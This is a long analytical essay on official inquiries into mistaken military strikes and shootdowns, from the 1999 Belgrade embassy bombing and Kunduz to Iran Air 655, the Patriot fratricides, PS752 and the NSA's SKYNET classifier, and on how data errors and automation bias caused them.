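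European Command ran one check on the location, comparing the coordinates on the target sheet with those in the database. The two sets were bound to match, because an analyst at the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, then the military's map-maker, had entered the database coordinates for the building the CIA had already chosen. Tenet and Pickering both called the process circular. *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, the former intelligence officer's essay, says that a slide of the target reached President Clinton and that the attack plan listed the building as "Belgrade Warehouse 1".

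The no-strike check should have been an independent safeguard, because a list that showed an embassy at the site would have exposed the error however the building had been located. But the databases held a stale record that placed the embassy at the site it had left in 1996, some four miles away in Old Belgrade. American diplomats had visited the new building, its address was in the phone book, and a US report from 1997 gave it correctly, but nobody entered it in the databases. Staff had not compiled the no-strike list independently of the target databases, so it repeated the old address. When staff searched for protected sites around the target, they found none.

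The old address still misled people after the bombing. One Pentagon briefer said that when he heard about the embassy, he looked for the nearest target on that night's list and came up with the defence ministry in Old Belgrade.

Tenet, the director of central intelligence, explained the neglect by saying that analysts built the databases "to catalog targets not non-targets". They updated military sites first because those could threaten American forces. Embassies were a low priority, except for America's own, whose locations the military needed for evacuations. He described database work as "low visibility, unrewarding, and unappreciated", and said it was often the first to be cut when money was short. Hess (2000), in *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures*, reported for the news agency UPI that Tenet had given a similar warning in a secret strategy paper two months before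 the bombing. The paper called for accurate, current databases instead of a burst of updating in a crisis.

The MIDB, the database described at the start, was probably one of those with the wrong address, but this is an inference. Tenet, Pickering and Hamre did not name it. In a message to CIA staff a week after the bombing (CIA, 1999), Tenet blamed databases belonging to the DIA, the mapping agency and European Command. The DIA manages the MIDB, and in 2018 C4ISRNET's *The Department of Defense is going to Mars, just not that one* gave the database's age as 20 years, which would mean it was in use or nearly so by 1999.

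### The officer who telephoned Naples

One intelligence officer doubted the location. Targeting was not part of his job, but he learned of the proposed target by chance and remembered seeing information, a few years earlier, that placed the directorate a block away. On 4 May, three days before the strike, he telephoned an officer at the campaign's headquarters in Naples to say that the location looked wrong and that he was trying to sort it out. That evening he found information that supported him, but he didn't manage to pass it on before leaving for two days of training.

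When he returned on Friday afternoon, he was surprised to find the target on that night's list. He couldn't reach the man he had spoken to. Another officer in Naples told him the aircraft was already on its way. He tried to explain that the building might not be the directorate's headquarters, but people in Europe later said they thought he meant it was another legitimate directorate building. Tenet admitted that recollections of the call differ. Nobody told the senior officers who could have stopped the bomber.

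He thought it was the wrong building but never suspected that it was an embassy. The process gave him no formal way to raise his doubt, so he had to phone colleagues, who could interpret his calls in whatever way caused the least trouble.

After the bombing, the government ordered its departments to report whenever a foreign embassy moved, and the DIA set up a quick procedure for urgent corrections. According to Nextgov's *DIA tackles flow of intelligence* (1999), the agency also began a larger project to link its documents and databases within five years, so that a single correction would appear everywhere at once. The project's manager said that analysts would then all know that a building "is not a tank factory anymore, it's a hospital". The links would not have helped with the embassy's new address, because nobody had entered it, and they would spread a wrong coordinate as quickly as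 a correct one. According to press accounts of Minab, such gaps between systems still existed twenty years later.

### China's rejection and the claim of intent

China rejected the American explanation. The Independent reported that state television broadcast a 15-minute rebuttal of Pickering's presentation, and that the foreign ministry said blaming an old map was not good enough. Pickering had in fact said the bombing was "not due solely to a 'map error'", but he also conceded that early American statements had been confused and contradictory.

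In October 1999 the London Observer and the Danish newspaper Politiken reported that the United States had bombed the embassy deliberately, after learning that it was transmitting Yugoslav army radio signals. They cited unnamed NATO military sources, according to *New York Times Reports on Embassy Bombing Investigation* by FAIR, an American group that monitors the press. The location of the damage also added to suspicion. American officials told Schmitt (1999), in *Two Victims in U.S. Raid Reportedly Were Spies*, that the bombs had destroyed the embassy's intelligence centre and that two of the three dead were intelligence officers, whereas China and Pickering had said they were journalists.

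Pickering's main argument against a plot was that the failures were separate and that some went back to 1997, when no one could have foreseen the war. This is convincing about the databases, since nobody would plant an old address two years in advance, but less convincing about the coordinate. Someone who knew where the embassy was, and knew that the databases had it wrong, would only have had to choose the building, because checks against those databases would not have flagged it.

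There is no good public evidence that anybody deliberately targeted the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The claim of intent relies on anonymous sources, while the officials who called the bombing a mistake described an embarrassing method in enough detail that anyone with a street map could test it. *27 Years Later* quotes The New York Times, which sent a reporter to Europe for over a month to investigate the allegation, as calling the bombing "an immense error, perfectly packaged". A mistake is much more likely, though nearly all of the detailed evidence comes from the US government, which carried out the bombing.

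### Sayyd Alma Kalay, 2001

The wrong coordinate in the Belgrade case was in the files for about three weeks, while the one at Sayyd Alma Kalay, a village north of Kandahar, existed for a few minutes. On 5 December 2001, American Special Forces were in the village with Hamid Karzai, soon to be Afghanistan's interim leader, and his fighters. A satellite-guided bomb from a B-52 hit their own command post, killing three American soldiers and at least five of their Afghan allies.

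The Washington Post published an explanation in March 2002, citing a senior defense official. An Air Force controller on the ground had used a handheld GPS receiver to calculate the coordinates of a Taliban position. The battery died, and when he replaced it, the receiver restarted and, as designed, displayed its own location. The controller didn't know about this default and read those coordinates to the bomber's crew.

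The receiver and the bomb both worked correctly, and the coordinate was accurate, but it gave the position of the man holding the receiver. This upstream data error came from a sensor setting that nobody noticed. Such an error is hard to catch at the receiving end because the caller's coordinates look as plausible as the enemy's. Catching it would have required comparing the coordinate with the known position of the American troops, and the official did not mention such a comparison, or anyone having doubts, in his explanation. He regarded the accident as a training problem, which seems fair, although users would not have needed training to avoid this error if the receiver had returned to a blank screen.

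### The hospital in Kunduz, 2015

In Kunduz, unlike in Belgrade, the no-strike list had the protected building in the right place, but an American aircraft destroyed the building anyway. It was a trauma centre run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), also known as Doctors Without Borders. US Central Command had entered it in its no-strike database in October 2014. When the Taliban captured the city in late September 2015, MSF sent the coordinates again to several American and Afghan headquarters.

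The army's investigating officer was a major general from outside Afghanistan, whose report appeared in redacted form the following spring. Hickman (2016), in *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres*, explains how the list failed to reach the people who needed it. On the night of 2 October, an AC-130U gunship, a large aircraft that circles a target and fires guns from its side, took off 69 minutes early because American soldiers had reported being in a fight. The crew left without the usual briefing or current data. On the way, one of the aircraft's communication systems failed, which cut off information from several headquarters. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* concludes that the crew had no ready access to the no-strike database during the attack.

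The intended target was an Afghan intelligence service compound that the Taliban had taken and Afghan special forces planned to clear. An American controller with the troops on the ground gave the gunship the compound's coordinates. The aircraft had avoided a threat from surface-to-air weapons and was flying a defensive pattern that made its sensors less accurate. When the crew pointed a camera at the coordinates, they saw the middle of a field.

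The crew looked for a possible target and found a large compound about 300 metres away, which was the hospital. The navigator told the controller that the coordinate led to a field, described the compound and asked if it was the right one. The controller asked the American ground commander, who asked the Afghans, and a yes came back about 15 seconds later. Neither the controller nor the commander could see the compound from where he was.

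The gunship then moved directly over the city, where its sensors were more accurate, and a crew member entered the original coordinate again. This time the camera showed a different compound, about 400 metres from the hospital. He thought it looked like a county prison, and it was the real target. The coordinate from the ground had been correct, and the offset had come from the aircraft.

The crew had two possible targets and asked for a description of the right one. The Afghans' description, relayed to the crew, was of an outer wall with several buildings inside it and an arched gate. When the crew asked which side the gate was on, they were told north. The hospital fitted this description well enough, as many walled compounds would, so the crew went back to it. They had trusted a vague description over a precise coordinate, perhaps because the coordinate had already seemed wrong once.

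Before firing, the crew asked the controller to confirm that the target was the T-shaped building. This question gave the controller the detail the crew wanted to check. The controller confirmed it and cleared them to engage.

Some of the crew had misgivings. One said of the controller, "He is being very vague". Another couldn't tell whether the nine people walking about below were carrying anything, and nobody on board saw a hostile act. When told of the nine men, the controller replied at once that the Taliban held the compound and that the men were therefore hostile. Hickman found that this directly violated the command's tactical guidance. The crew asked for the rule that authorised the attack and were given one that Hickman judged did not apply. They watched the building for 68 minutes but gave higher command its location only seconds before they opened fire. They could have read out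 its coordinates at any point in that time, and a headquarters with the no-strike list might have recognised it.

The gunship fired 211 rounds in half an hour. Hospital staff began calling American officials about 11 minutes in, but those officials needed nearly 20 minutes to work out which aircraft was firing at what. Hickman counted 30 dead and 37 wounded. Doctors Without Borders (2016) reports 42 dead, including 14 of its staff.

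The upstream data error was small: a sensor pointed to the wrong place, and the crew noticed within minutes. Such an error is much easier to notice when the coordinate falls in a field than when it falls on an office block. The deaths followed from the way the crew and the ground force then tried to resolve the error. They relied on matching a description, without access to the database that held the correct record of the hospital. Central Command also found that the building had no internationally recognised medical symbol that the crew could readily see at night.

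### The drone strike in Kabul, 2021

The last of the four cases was mostly a mistake of perception. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, an American drone fired a missile at a car in a family's courtyard, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, investigated the strike. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that he interviewed 29 people and that his full report is classified, so the public has only his press conference and a few briefings to rely on.

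A team in Qatar was responsible for preventing further attacks on the evacuation. Roque reports in *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* that the team wrongly identified Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, as a possible threat and followed him as he drove around Kabul. Said called the team's interpretation of the intelligence flawed. Kaufman and Liebermann report in CNN's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that he attributed the deaths to execution errors combined with confirmation bias (the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes) and communication breakdowns. An AP report carried by TribLive adds that the team was receiving a large number of warnings about attacks.

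The missile hit the car the analysts had been following all day, and nothing in Said's public summary points to a wrong coordinate or an outdated database entry. A threat report may have started the suspicion. The team then had hours of live video that could have corrected it, but they interpreted ordinary errands as preparations for an attack. Because the video was live, fresher data would not have prevented the error.

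Said found that careful study of the video shows a child at the compound two minutes before the launch. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the teams operating the surveillance platforms could add context only through a secure chat channel. It also reports that Said recommended better information sharing, better assessment of whether civilians were present, and a procedure to counter confirmation bias. Such a procedure might assign one person to argue that the man in the car is harmless. In Belgrade, that person would have needed to check the target's address, for example in a phone book.

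### What an inquiry can establish

Investigators with access to cockpit recordings, target folders and witnesses under orders to cooperate can find things that outsiders seldom could. Without Hickman's team, the public would not know that the Kunduz crew had the real target on camera before they returned to the hospital. The Belgrade and Kunduz accounts give the order of events, so a reader can ask what would have happened if one step had gone differently, which is about as close to proof of cause as a single accident allows.

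The official inquiries give little indication of how common such errors are. Hamre told Congress that NATO had attacked over 900 targets in Yugoslavia and caused unintended damage in 30 instances. In ten of these, the weapons hit the right target but also killed civilians. Human error in identifying the target caused three and mechanical failure caused two. Another was the bombing of the Chinese embassy, the only case he knew of in which planners had identified the wrong building as the location of a legitimate target. He said the system had worked for 99.9% of targets, but the Pentagon had not yet established the cause of 14 of the 30 instances.

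The rate of one in 900 also includes only errors that were obvious after the strike. The United States knew within hours that it had hit the wrong building because the building was the Chinese embassy. If the officer's pencil lines had led to an empty office block, even a perfect no-strike list would not have flagged it, and the damage assessment would probably have recorded a destroyed headquarters.

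In all of these cases the military or the intelligence agencies investigated themselves, with modest arrangements for independence. Hickman and his two deputies came from outside Afghanistan but reported to General John Campbell, who commanded the forces they were investigating. Pentagon officials regarded Said as independent because he had no direct connection with operations in Afghanistan, though he was a serving general. After the CIA's inspector general reported on the Belgrade bombing, the agency's own accountability board sent back questions that the report had left unanswered, including whether anybody had passed on doubts about the directorate's location, according to a memo in the CIA's *IG Investigation of Chinese Embassy Bombing* (2009).

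Institutions that investigate themselves can still admit fault. Hickman blamed "leadership failures at many levels", and Tenet accepted ultimate responsibility for the intelligence failure. The risk is that the person who commissions an inquiry also decides which causes count, and can exclude upstream errors because they are rarely the proximate cause of a strike. Campbell set Hickman specific questions and approved his answers. He approved only three paragraphs and two single sentences of the general findings and disapproved the rest, saying they concerned matters "unrelated to the proximate cause of the strike".

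## Official inquiries into aircraft misidentified by air defences

Air-defence crews rarely have the 68 minutes that the gunship crew at Kunduz spent watching the hospital before firing, because whatever is approaching may reach them first. Their software turns radar echoes into a list of moving objects and, in some systems, gives a likely identity for each. The crew then has minutes, or less than one, to decide whether to trust that information. Governments have investigated in some detail three cases in which air defences shot down misidentified aircraft: an Iranian airliner in 1988, two friendly jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in 2020.

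### Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at an Iran Air Airbus over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The scheduled flight to Dubai had left 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with Iran's air force. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when it fired. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard to keep another on target that books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the control room.

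Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation. His findings, in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), are based largely on the ship's data tapes, which recorded sensor measurements second by second. Fogarty worked for Central Command, which oversaw the task force commander who had agreed to the shot. Iran did not supply the flight recorders.

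The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that had been used little in battle. Its radar detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away, just after take-off, and the computer opened a track, a numbered file that it kept updating with the object's position, course, speed and altitude. To read these values, an operator "hooks" the track by selecting it on a console. The radar couldn't show an aircraft's size, and Aegis did not work out its type. People entered the identity, which in this case was initially "unknown, assumed enemy". The large screens that the captain watched showed tracks as labelled symbols, without their altitude.

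The crew also had transponder codes as evidence of the aircraft's identity. A transponder is a radio that answers an electronic challenge with a code, and armed forces use it for identification friend or foe (IFF). The airliner answered throughout its flight with code 6760 in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. Mode II is a military mode, and Airbus had never delivered an airliner equipped with it.

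The false identity came from a separate IFF panel. The sailor in charge of identification selected the airliner on his console as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on the console moved with the aircraft, but the panel accepted replies only from a chosen distance, which he had to change by hand. He left it set to Bandar Abbas. The panel then displayed a Mode II reply, code 1100, which the navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty attributed the reply to a military aircraft on the ground at the airport, which nobody identified, and to weather that carried the signal unusually far over the sea that morning.

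The sailor announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and a colleague labelled the track "F-14" on the large screen. Within about three minutes of the airliner's take-off, an error in a sensor setting had led to a wrong label. The computer's own file on the airliner never contained a Mode II reply.

### The reused track number

The Vincennes at first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was following the same aircraft, and the two ships shared their tracks over a data link. When two ships report one object, the system should merge the entries under one number. The airliner became track 4131, and the computer reassigned the number 4474. About two minutes before the missile launch, an operator on the Vincennes selected track 4474 for five seconds. By then the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 11,900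 feet and 448 knots.

According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, this reuse contributed directly to the disaster. Captain Will Rogers asked for an update on 4474, the number he remembered, and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. That information was correct, but it described a US Navy jet. In the workshop example's terms, this would be a wrong association, because both files were correct but an outdated number linked one aircraft to the other's data.

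Fogarty does not give this explanation. He found that the link had never assigned one number to two objects at the same time, and concluded that no "track crossover" had occurred. But two aircraft could still have had the same number at different times. The speeds are also consistent with the explanation, because the ship later reported 445 knots and the airliner never flew much above 385. The timing fits less well. Track 4474 dropped out of the system about 40 seconds after the operator looked at it, which was at or before the time Fogarty estimated that reports of a descent began to reach Captain Rogers. The tapes don't resolve this because they did not record what Rogers and his air-warfare adviser had selected on their consoles. The reused number is a plausible source of the wrong speed, but whether it led to the decision to fire is less certain.

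### What the tapes recorded

| | The ship's report later that day | Data tapes around the time of launch |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet, descending | 12,950 feet, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Military code (Mode II) | 1100 | None |
| Shared code (Mode III) | 6675 | 6760 |

The altitude error is the hardest of these to explain. For about the last half-minute before the decision, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, while his console showed it climbing. Fogarty suggested that he had read out the range, which was falling, and listeners mistook it for altitude, or that he had confused the two figures himself. Navy medical specialists proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of the story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The aircraft passed through the reported altitude of 7,800 feet only as it fell,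 33 seconds after the missile hit.

Rogers' air-warfare adviser passed on the reports of a descent without checking the readout on his own console. He explained that data meant nothing to him at the time "because I reacted to people", whom he knew to be reliable. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it.

Two crew members on the Sides took the aircraft for an airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, so did their captain, David Carlson, who said nothing because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own. A US Naval Institute account likewise says that track 4131 had not behaved like a combat aircraft. Fogarty's timeline records only that Carlson judged the aircraft no threat, partly because of what F-14s could do against ships, which suggests that he had not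 ruled out a fighter.

Senior officers disagreed about whether the errors mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's data alone. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been an unidentified contact that had come from a military airfield, was heading for the ship and was ignoring its warnings. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

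Crowe has a good case on the transponder code, since a hostile pilot could fake it or switch the transponder off, but he is less convincing on altitude, which Fogarty considered one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was not hostile. Rogers had already held his fire at 20 miles because the aircraft was not emitting the signals he expected from a fighter, so evidence against a threat could make him wait.

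The wrong figures also reached the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first described the aircraft as diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet at more than 500 miles an hour, outside the air corridor. The aircraft was actually climbing, flying more slowly, and inside the corridor, which was 20 miles wide.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

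During the invasion of Iraq, crews operating Patriot, an American system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles, shot down two friendly jets and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March, and both crew members died. The Register (2004) reports that on 2 April two Patriot missiles brought down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

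The public record is much fuller for the Tornado. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, the battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated an anti-radiation missile heading straight for it. Such missiles home in on radars, so the crew had reason to fear for their lives. They sent an IFF challenge, got no answer and fired. They had about one minute to decide, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence.

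Patriot's computer classifies a track by comparing its flight path and other features, including a missing IFF reply, with stored criteria. The programmed criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world, although Iraq was the only enemy. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent towards the airfield. The upstream data error was in the criteria, which led the computer to mislabel a jet whose position and movement it had measured correctly. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

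Coalition aircraft identified themselves with an encrypted code, Mode 4, and a simpler unencrypted one, Mode 1, but neither worked between the Tornado and the battery. The battery could send Mode 4 challenges, but the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that did not necessarily trigger a cockpit warning. The navigator had checked the switches, and ground staff had tested the equipment before take-off. The battery could not use Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes into its equipment. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, though if the power failure disabled all of the Tornado's identification equipment, the aircraft could not have answered in Mode 1 either.

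The battery also lacked its own communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the air traffic. The investigators thought that a crew with that picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, stressed that no single cause was to blame.

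A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board (2005), examined both shootings, though its full report is classified. Its public summary says that Patriot classified one of the jets as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The second must have been the Navy F/A-18, but the summary doesn't explain how Patriot mistook it for a ballistic missile. The board criticises Mode 4 more sharply than the British do. It says Mode 4 performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and is puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it.

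Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, a ratio that the board rounds to 4,000 to one. With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a very accurate classifier produces a large share of false alarms. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. The true error rate is not public, but the US Army Research Laboratory puts friendly-fire incidents at 18% of Patriot's engagements in the war, which matches two out of eleven.

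In April 2003, the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* named the "automated engagement mode" as a suspect, along with IFF, and the Defense Science Board found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic". In the British account, however, the crew that shot down the Tornado had time to think and launched the missile themselves. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not dwelt on false alarms. According to an army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied".

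Trusting the software makes sense when many missiles are incoming, because hesitation can kill the people the battery is protecting. But when the sky was full of friendly aircraft, the same trust led to automation bias, which researchers have since studied in controlled experiments.

### Flight 752, 2020

Early on 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, a Revolutionary Guards unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752. The airliner had just left Tehran's Imam Khomeini airport, and all 176 people on board died. The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) traces the disaster to a missile launcher whose north reference was wrong. Janes (2020) identifies the launcher as a Tor-M1, a tracked vehicle that carries its own radar and missiles.

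A radar on a vehicle measures an aircraft's direction relative to the vehicle. To turn that into a compass bearing, the system must know which way the vehicle is facing, so the crew has to realign the system after a move. According to the Iranian investigators, this crew made a mistake in the realignment, and every direction on the operator's display was 107 degrees too large.

Bearings run clockwise from north, from 0 to 360 degrees. When the operator detected the airliner, it was at a true bearing of 143 degrees from the launcher, which is roughly south-east, and flying north-west on a course of 309 degrees. Adding the error gives what he saw:

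- Position: 143 + 107 = 250 degrees, or west-south-west.
- Course: 309 + 107 = 416, and 416 − 360 = 56 degrees, or roughly north-east.

An airliner climbing away from the airport thus appeared as an object approaching Tehran from the south-west. The text of the Iranian report gives the false course as 52 degrees, but its map shows 56. Janes noticed the discrepancy, and the calculation supports the map's figure.

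The error was hard to spot because it rotated the whole picture by the same amount. The aircraft's distance, speed and altitude remained correct, as did the angle at which it was closing on the launcher. The launcher could still aim accurately because the missiles needed only the target's direction relative to the vehicle. The operator could notice the error only by comparing the display with outside information, such as the position of the airport or a list of departing flights.

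The operator tried to report the target to the coordination centre 25 seconds after detecting it, but the message did not get through. Twenty seconds later he fired without an answer, although the rules gave him no authority to shoot if he couldn't reach the centre. When the aircraft kept flying, he fired again, half a minute after the first launch. Air traffic control had been receiving the airliner's transponder signals normally, and the military coordination centre had cleared the flight about 20 minutes before the launch.

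Iran's final report, in March 2021, put the misalignment at 105 degrees and largely repeated the earlier account. According to Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims*, the 285-page report blamed the air-defence unit for misidentifying the aircraft as a "hostile target". Werfelman (2021), in *Mistaken Identity*, adds that the report found the management of risk to civilian flights ineffective.

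Ukraine and Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, rejected the account as incomplete. Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, called the final report an attempt to hide the real causes. In *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, the Canadian government's forensic team points out that a misaligned radar would have shown earlier departures coming from the wrong direction too, and counts nine other flights. The team argues that the operator had very probably discussed some of them with his superiors, so somebody should have noticed the error. Iran would answer that the unit moved 100 metres shortly before five that morning and stayed on standby until five minutes before flight 752 took off. If so, the operator may never have seen the earlier flights on the misaligned display.

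*Forensic's Factual Analysis*, by the Canadian team, also criticizes Iran for giving no account of the steps the operator took to tell an airliner from a threat, or of his training and supervision. *Command and Control Failures*, another part of the team's work, says that Iran deliberately excluded the military causes and that the operator's superiors very likely missed numerous chances to stop him.

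The criticism that the inquiry left gaps is hard to answer, because an inquiry that explains a launcher's compass error in detail but says little about the people commanding it has examined only part of the cause. The claims about the commanders are less certain, because Canada had no access to the unit. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation A20F0002* explains that, under the international rules for accident investigations, the Board's expert could only review the facts that Iran released and monitor progress. The evidence for the misalignment itself also comes mainly from Iran. Canada's team thought the misalignment was likely but could not confirm how it arose.

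### Wrong data or misread data

The crew of the Vincennes mostly misread correct data. One badly set panel produced a false identification code, but the main system had the airliner's altitude, speed and true code throughout. Removing a human relay would have helped, and both Fogarty and Crowe wanted the navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens so that a captain would not depend on someone shouting it. A fully automatic ship might still have shot down the airliner. Its software would have needed a rule for unidentified aircraft approaching from Bandar Abbas, and that rule might have presumed them hostile, as the crew did.

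The Patriot crew correctly read a false label on their screen. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, which would help only if the operator had information that the computer lacked. A second soldier in the same isolated battery, looking at the same symbol, would have had little reason to object. Someone with the wider air picture might have objected, so the board's other recommendation, better sharing of information between air-defence systems, matters at least as much. Narrower criteria for assigning the label might have prevented the error without involving anyone else.

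If Iran's account is right, the Tor's display gave its operator a false direction, and he then misjudged an aircraft whose speed and altitude it showed correctly. An extra human check already existed, since he needed permission to fire, and Janes notes that the coordination centre might have caught the error. But the check depended on the operator choosing to wait while his radio was silent and he believed a missile was coming. A technical lock on the launcher could have enforced the rule, but it would also disable the launcher whenever an enemy jammed its communications. That is a serious drawback in a war, though probably one worth accepting beside an international airport that is still open.

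## Leaks and press investigations of people and places labelled as targets

Patriot's software misclassified friendly aircraft in 2003, and the mistakes came to light quickly because the pilots did not return. Intelligence agencies also use software to classify people. A false label on a person can stay in the files for years, and if it leads to a strike, the person killed may be counted as a militant.

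Neither the United States nor Israel has published an inquiry into the two best-known systems of this kind. Nearly everything the public knows about SKYNET, an American program for finding al-Qaeda couriers, comes from leaked slides. The main evidence about Israel's Lavender comes from six unnamed intelligence officers who spoke to a journalist.

### How the NSA scored phones

In June 2012, analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) prepared a presentation on a search of Pakistani phone records for people who behaved like couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, passed it to journalists, who published it three years later. The presentation, *SKYNET* (2015), is better evidence of the method than a second-hand account. But it also promotes the detector on behalf of the people who built it, and they called their results preliminary.

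The records were metadata, which show when and where a phone was used and which numbers it contacted, but not what anyone said. For each phone, the analysts calculated about 80 features, such as how many cell sites it had used and how many calls it received a day. The Intercept (2015), which published the slides, also describes a companion presentation in which analysts asked who had travelled from Peshawar to Lahore or Faisalabad and back in the past month. They treated frequent SIM card changes, overnight trips and airport visits as possible signs of a courier.

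The analysts had only seven known courier phones to learn from. To test a detector, they set one of the seven aside and trained the software to tell the other six from ordinary Pakistani phones. They then checked how high the phone they had set aside scored compared with 100,000 random phones, whose owners they assumed to be innocent. They repeated this for each of the seven.

A simple detector, which looked for phones close to the couriers' average, had to flag 20% of the other phones to find half of the courier phones. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, cut that false-alarm rate to 0.18%.

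To find more examples, the analysts then searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", pulled out the mobile numbers, and kept the ones with "interesting" travel patterns. After they added these to the training data, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008%, although the known couriers' phones ranked slightly lower on average.

This shortcut could easily have introduced label errors. A number may appear in a report about couriers because it belongs to a relative, a witness or a suspect who was later cleared, and the slides don't indicate that anyone checked. By using the filter, the analysts also picked examples partly for the behaviour that the software was supposed to find.

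### Fifty-five million phones

The NSA ran its detectors on about 55 million phones. At a false-alarm rate of 0.18%, they would wrongly flag about 99,000 phones. Critics often describe these as 99,000 innocent people, but the figure counts phones, and one person may own several.

As with Patriot's false alarms, the chance that a flagged phone really belongs to a courier depends on the base rate, meaning how common couriers are among all the phones. Nobody has published that number, so suppose there were 100 courier phones in Pakistan. A detector that misses half of them finds 50, and the share of its flags that are correct is:

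couriers found ÷ (couriers found + false alarms) = 50 ÷ (50 + 99,000) ≈ 0.05%

| Detector | False-alarm rate | False alarms in 55 million | Flags that are correct, if there are 100 courier phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couriers' average | 20% | 11,000,000 | about 1 in 220,000 |
| Random forest, known couriers only | 0.18% | 99,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Random forest, with numbers from reports | 0.008% | 4,400 | about 1 in 90 |

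Even if 1,000 of the phones belonged to couriers, about nine in ten of the best detector's flags would be wrong. Its true error rate could also easily be double 0.008%, because that figure amounts to only eight phones in a test on 100,000, and the analysts set the cut-off using a handful of known couriers.

However, the slides don't suggest that the NSA treated all 99,000 phones as suspects. Its analysts looked at the 500 highest-scoring phones, of which 21 were already under surveillance. A random pick of 500 would on average have included fewer than one, so the detector had found something real. But the other 479 phones had no prior surveillance to support their scores, and being under surveillance doesn't make somebody a courier. According to The Intercept, the people behind the top-scoring phones included members of Pakistan's spy agency and somebody described only as a "Sikh Extremist".

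### Why a journalist ranked high

One slide names Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as the probable owner of the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and also lists Al Jazeera as his employer. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group, and the NSA declined to explain the label.

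Zaidan's job is enough to explain his score. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and received his taped messages for broadcast. Letters found in bin Laden's house after his death show that al-Qaeda's members saw Zaidan as a journalist they could deal with. A reporter with such contacts has to go where couriers go and phone some of the same people. SKYNET may have measured his travel and calls correctly, but it had no feature for the purpose of a journey, and 100,000 random phones would have included few, if any, belonging to journalists who met al-Qaeda's leaders.

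Officials had probably labelled Zaidan a suspected terrorist before the program scored him. The slide lists a number for him from the US government's database of suspected terrorists, so The Intercept concluded that officials already had a file on him. The analysts presented his high score as a demonstration of what their program could do. If the NSA was already monitoring his phone because of a mistaken entry in that file, they would still have counted his score as evidence that the program worked. That test would have been as circular as European Command's check of the coordinates before the Belgrade bombing.

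### Whether anyone died because of a score

No public evidence shows that a strike was based on a SKYNET score. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", which indicates that phone data contributed to some strikes but not that SKYNET scores did.

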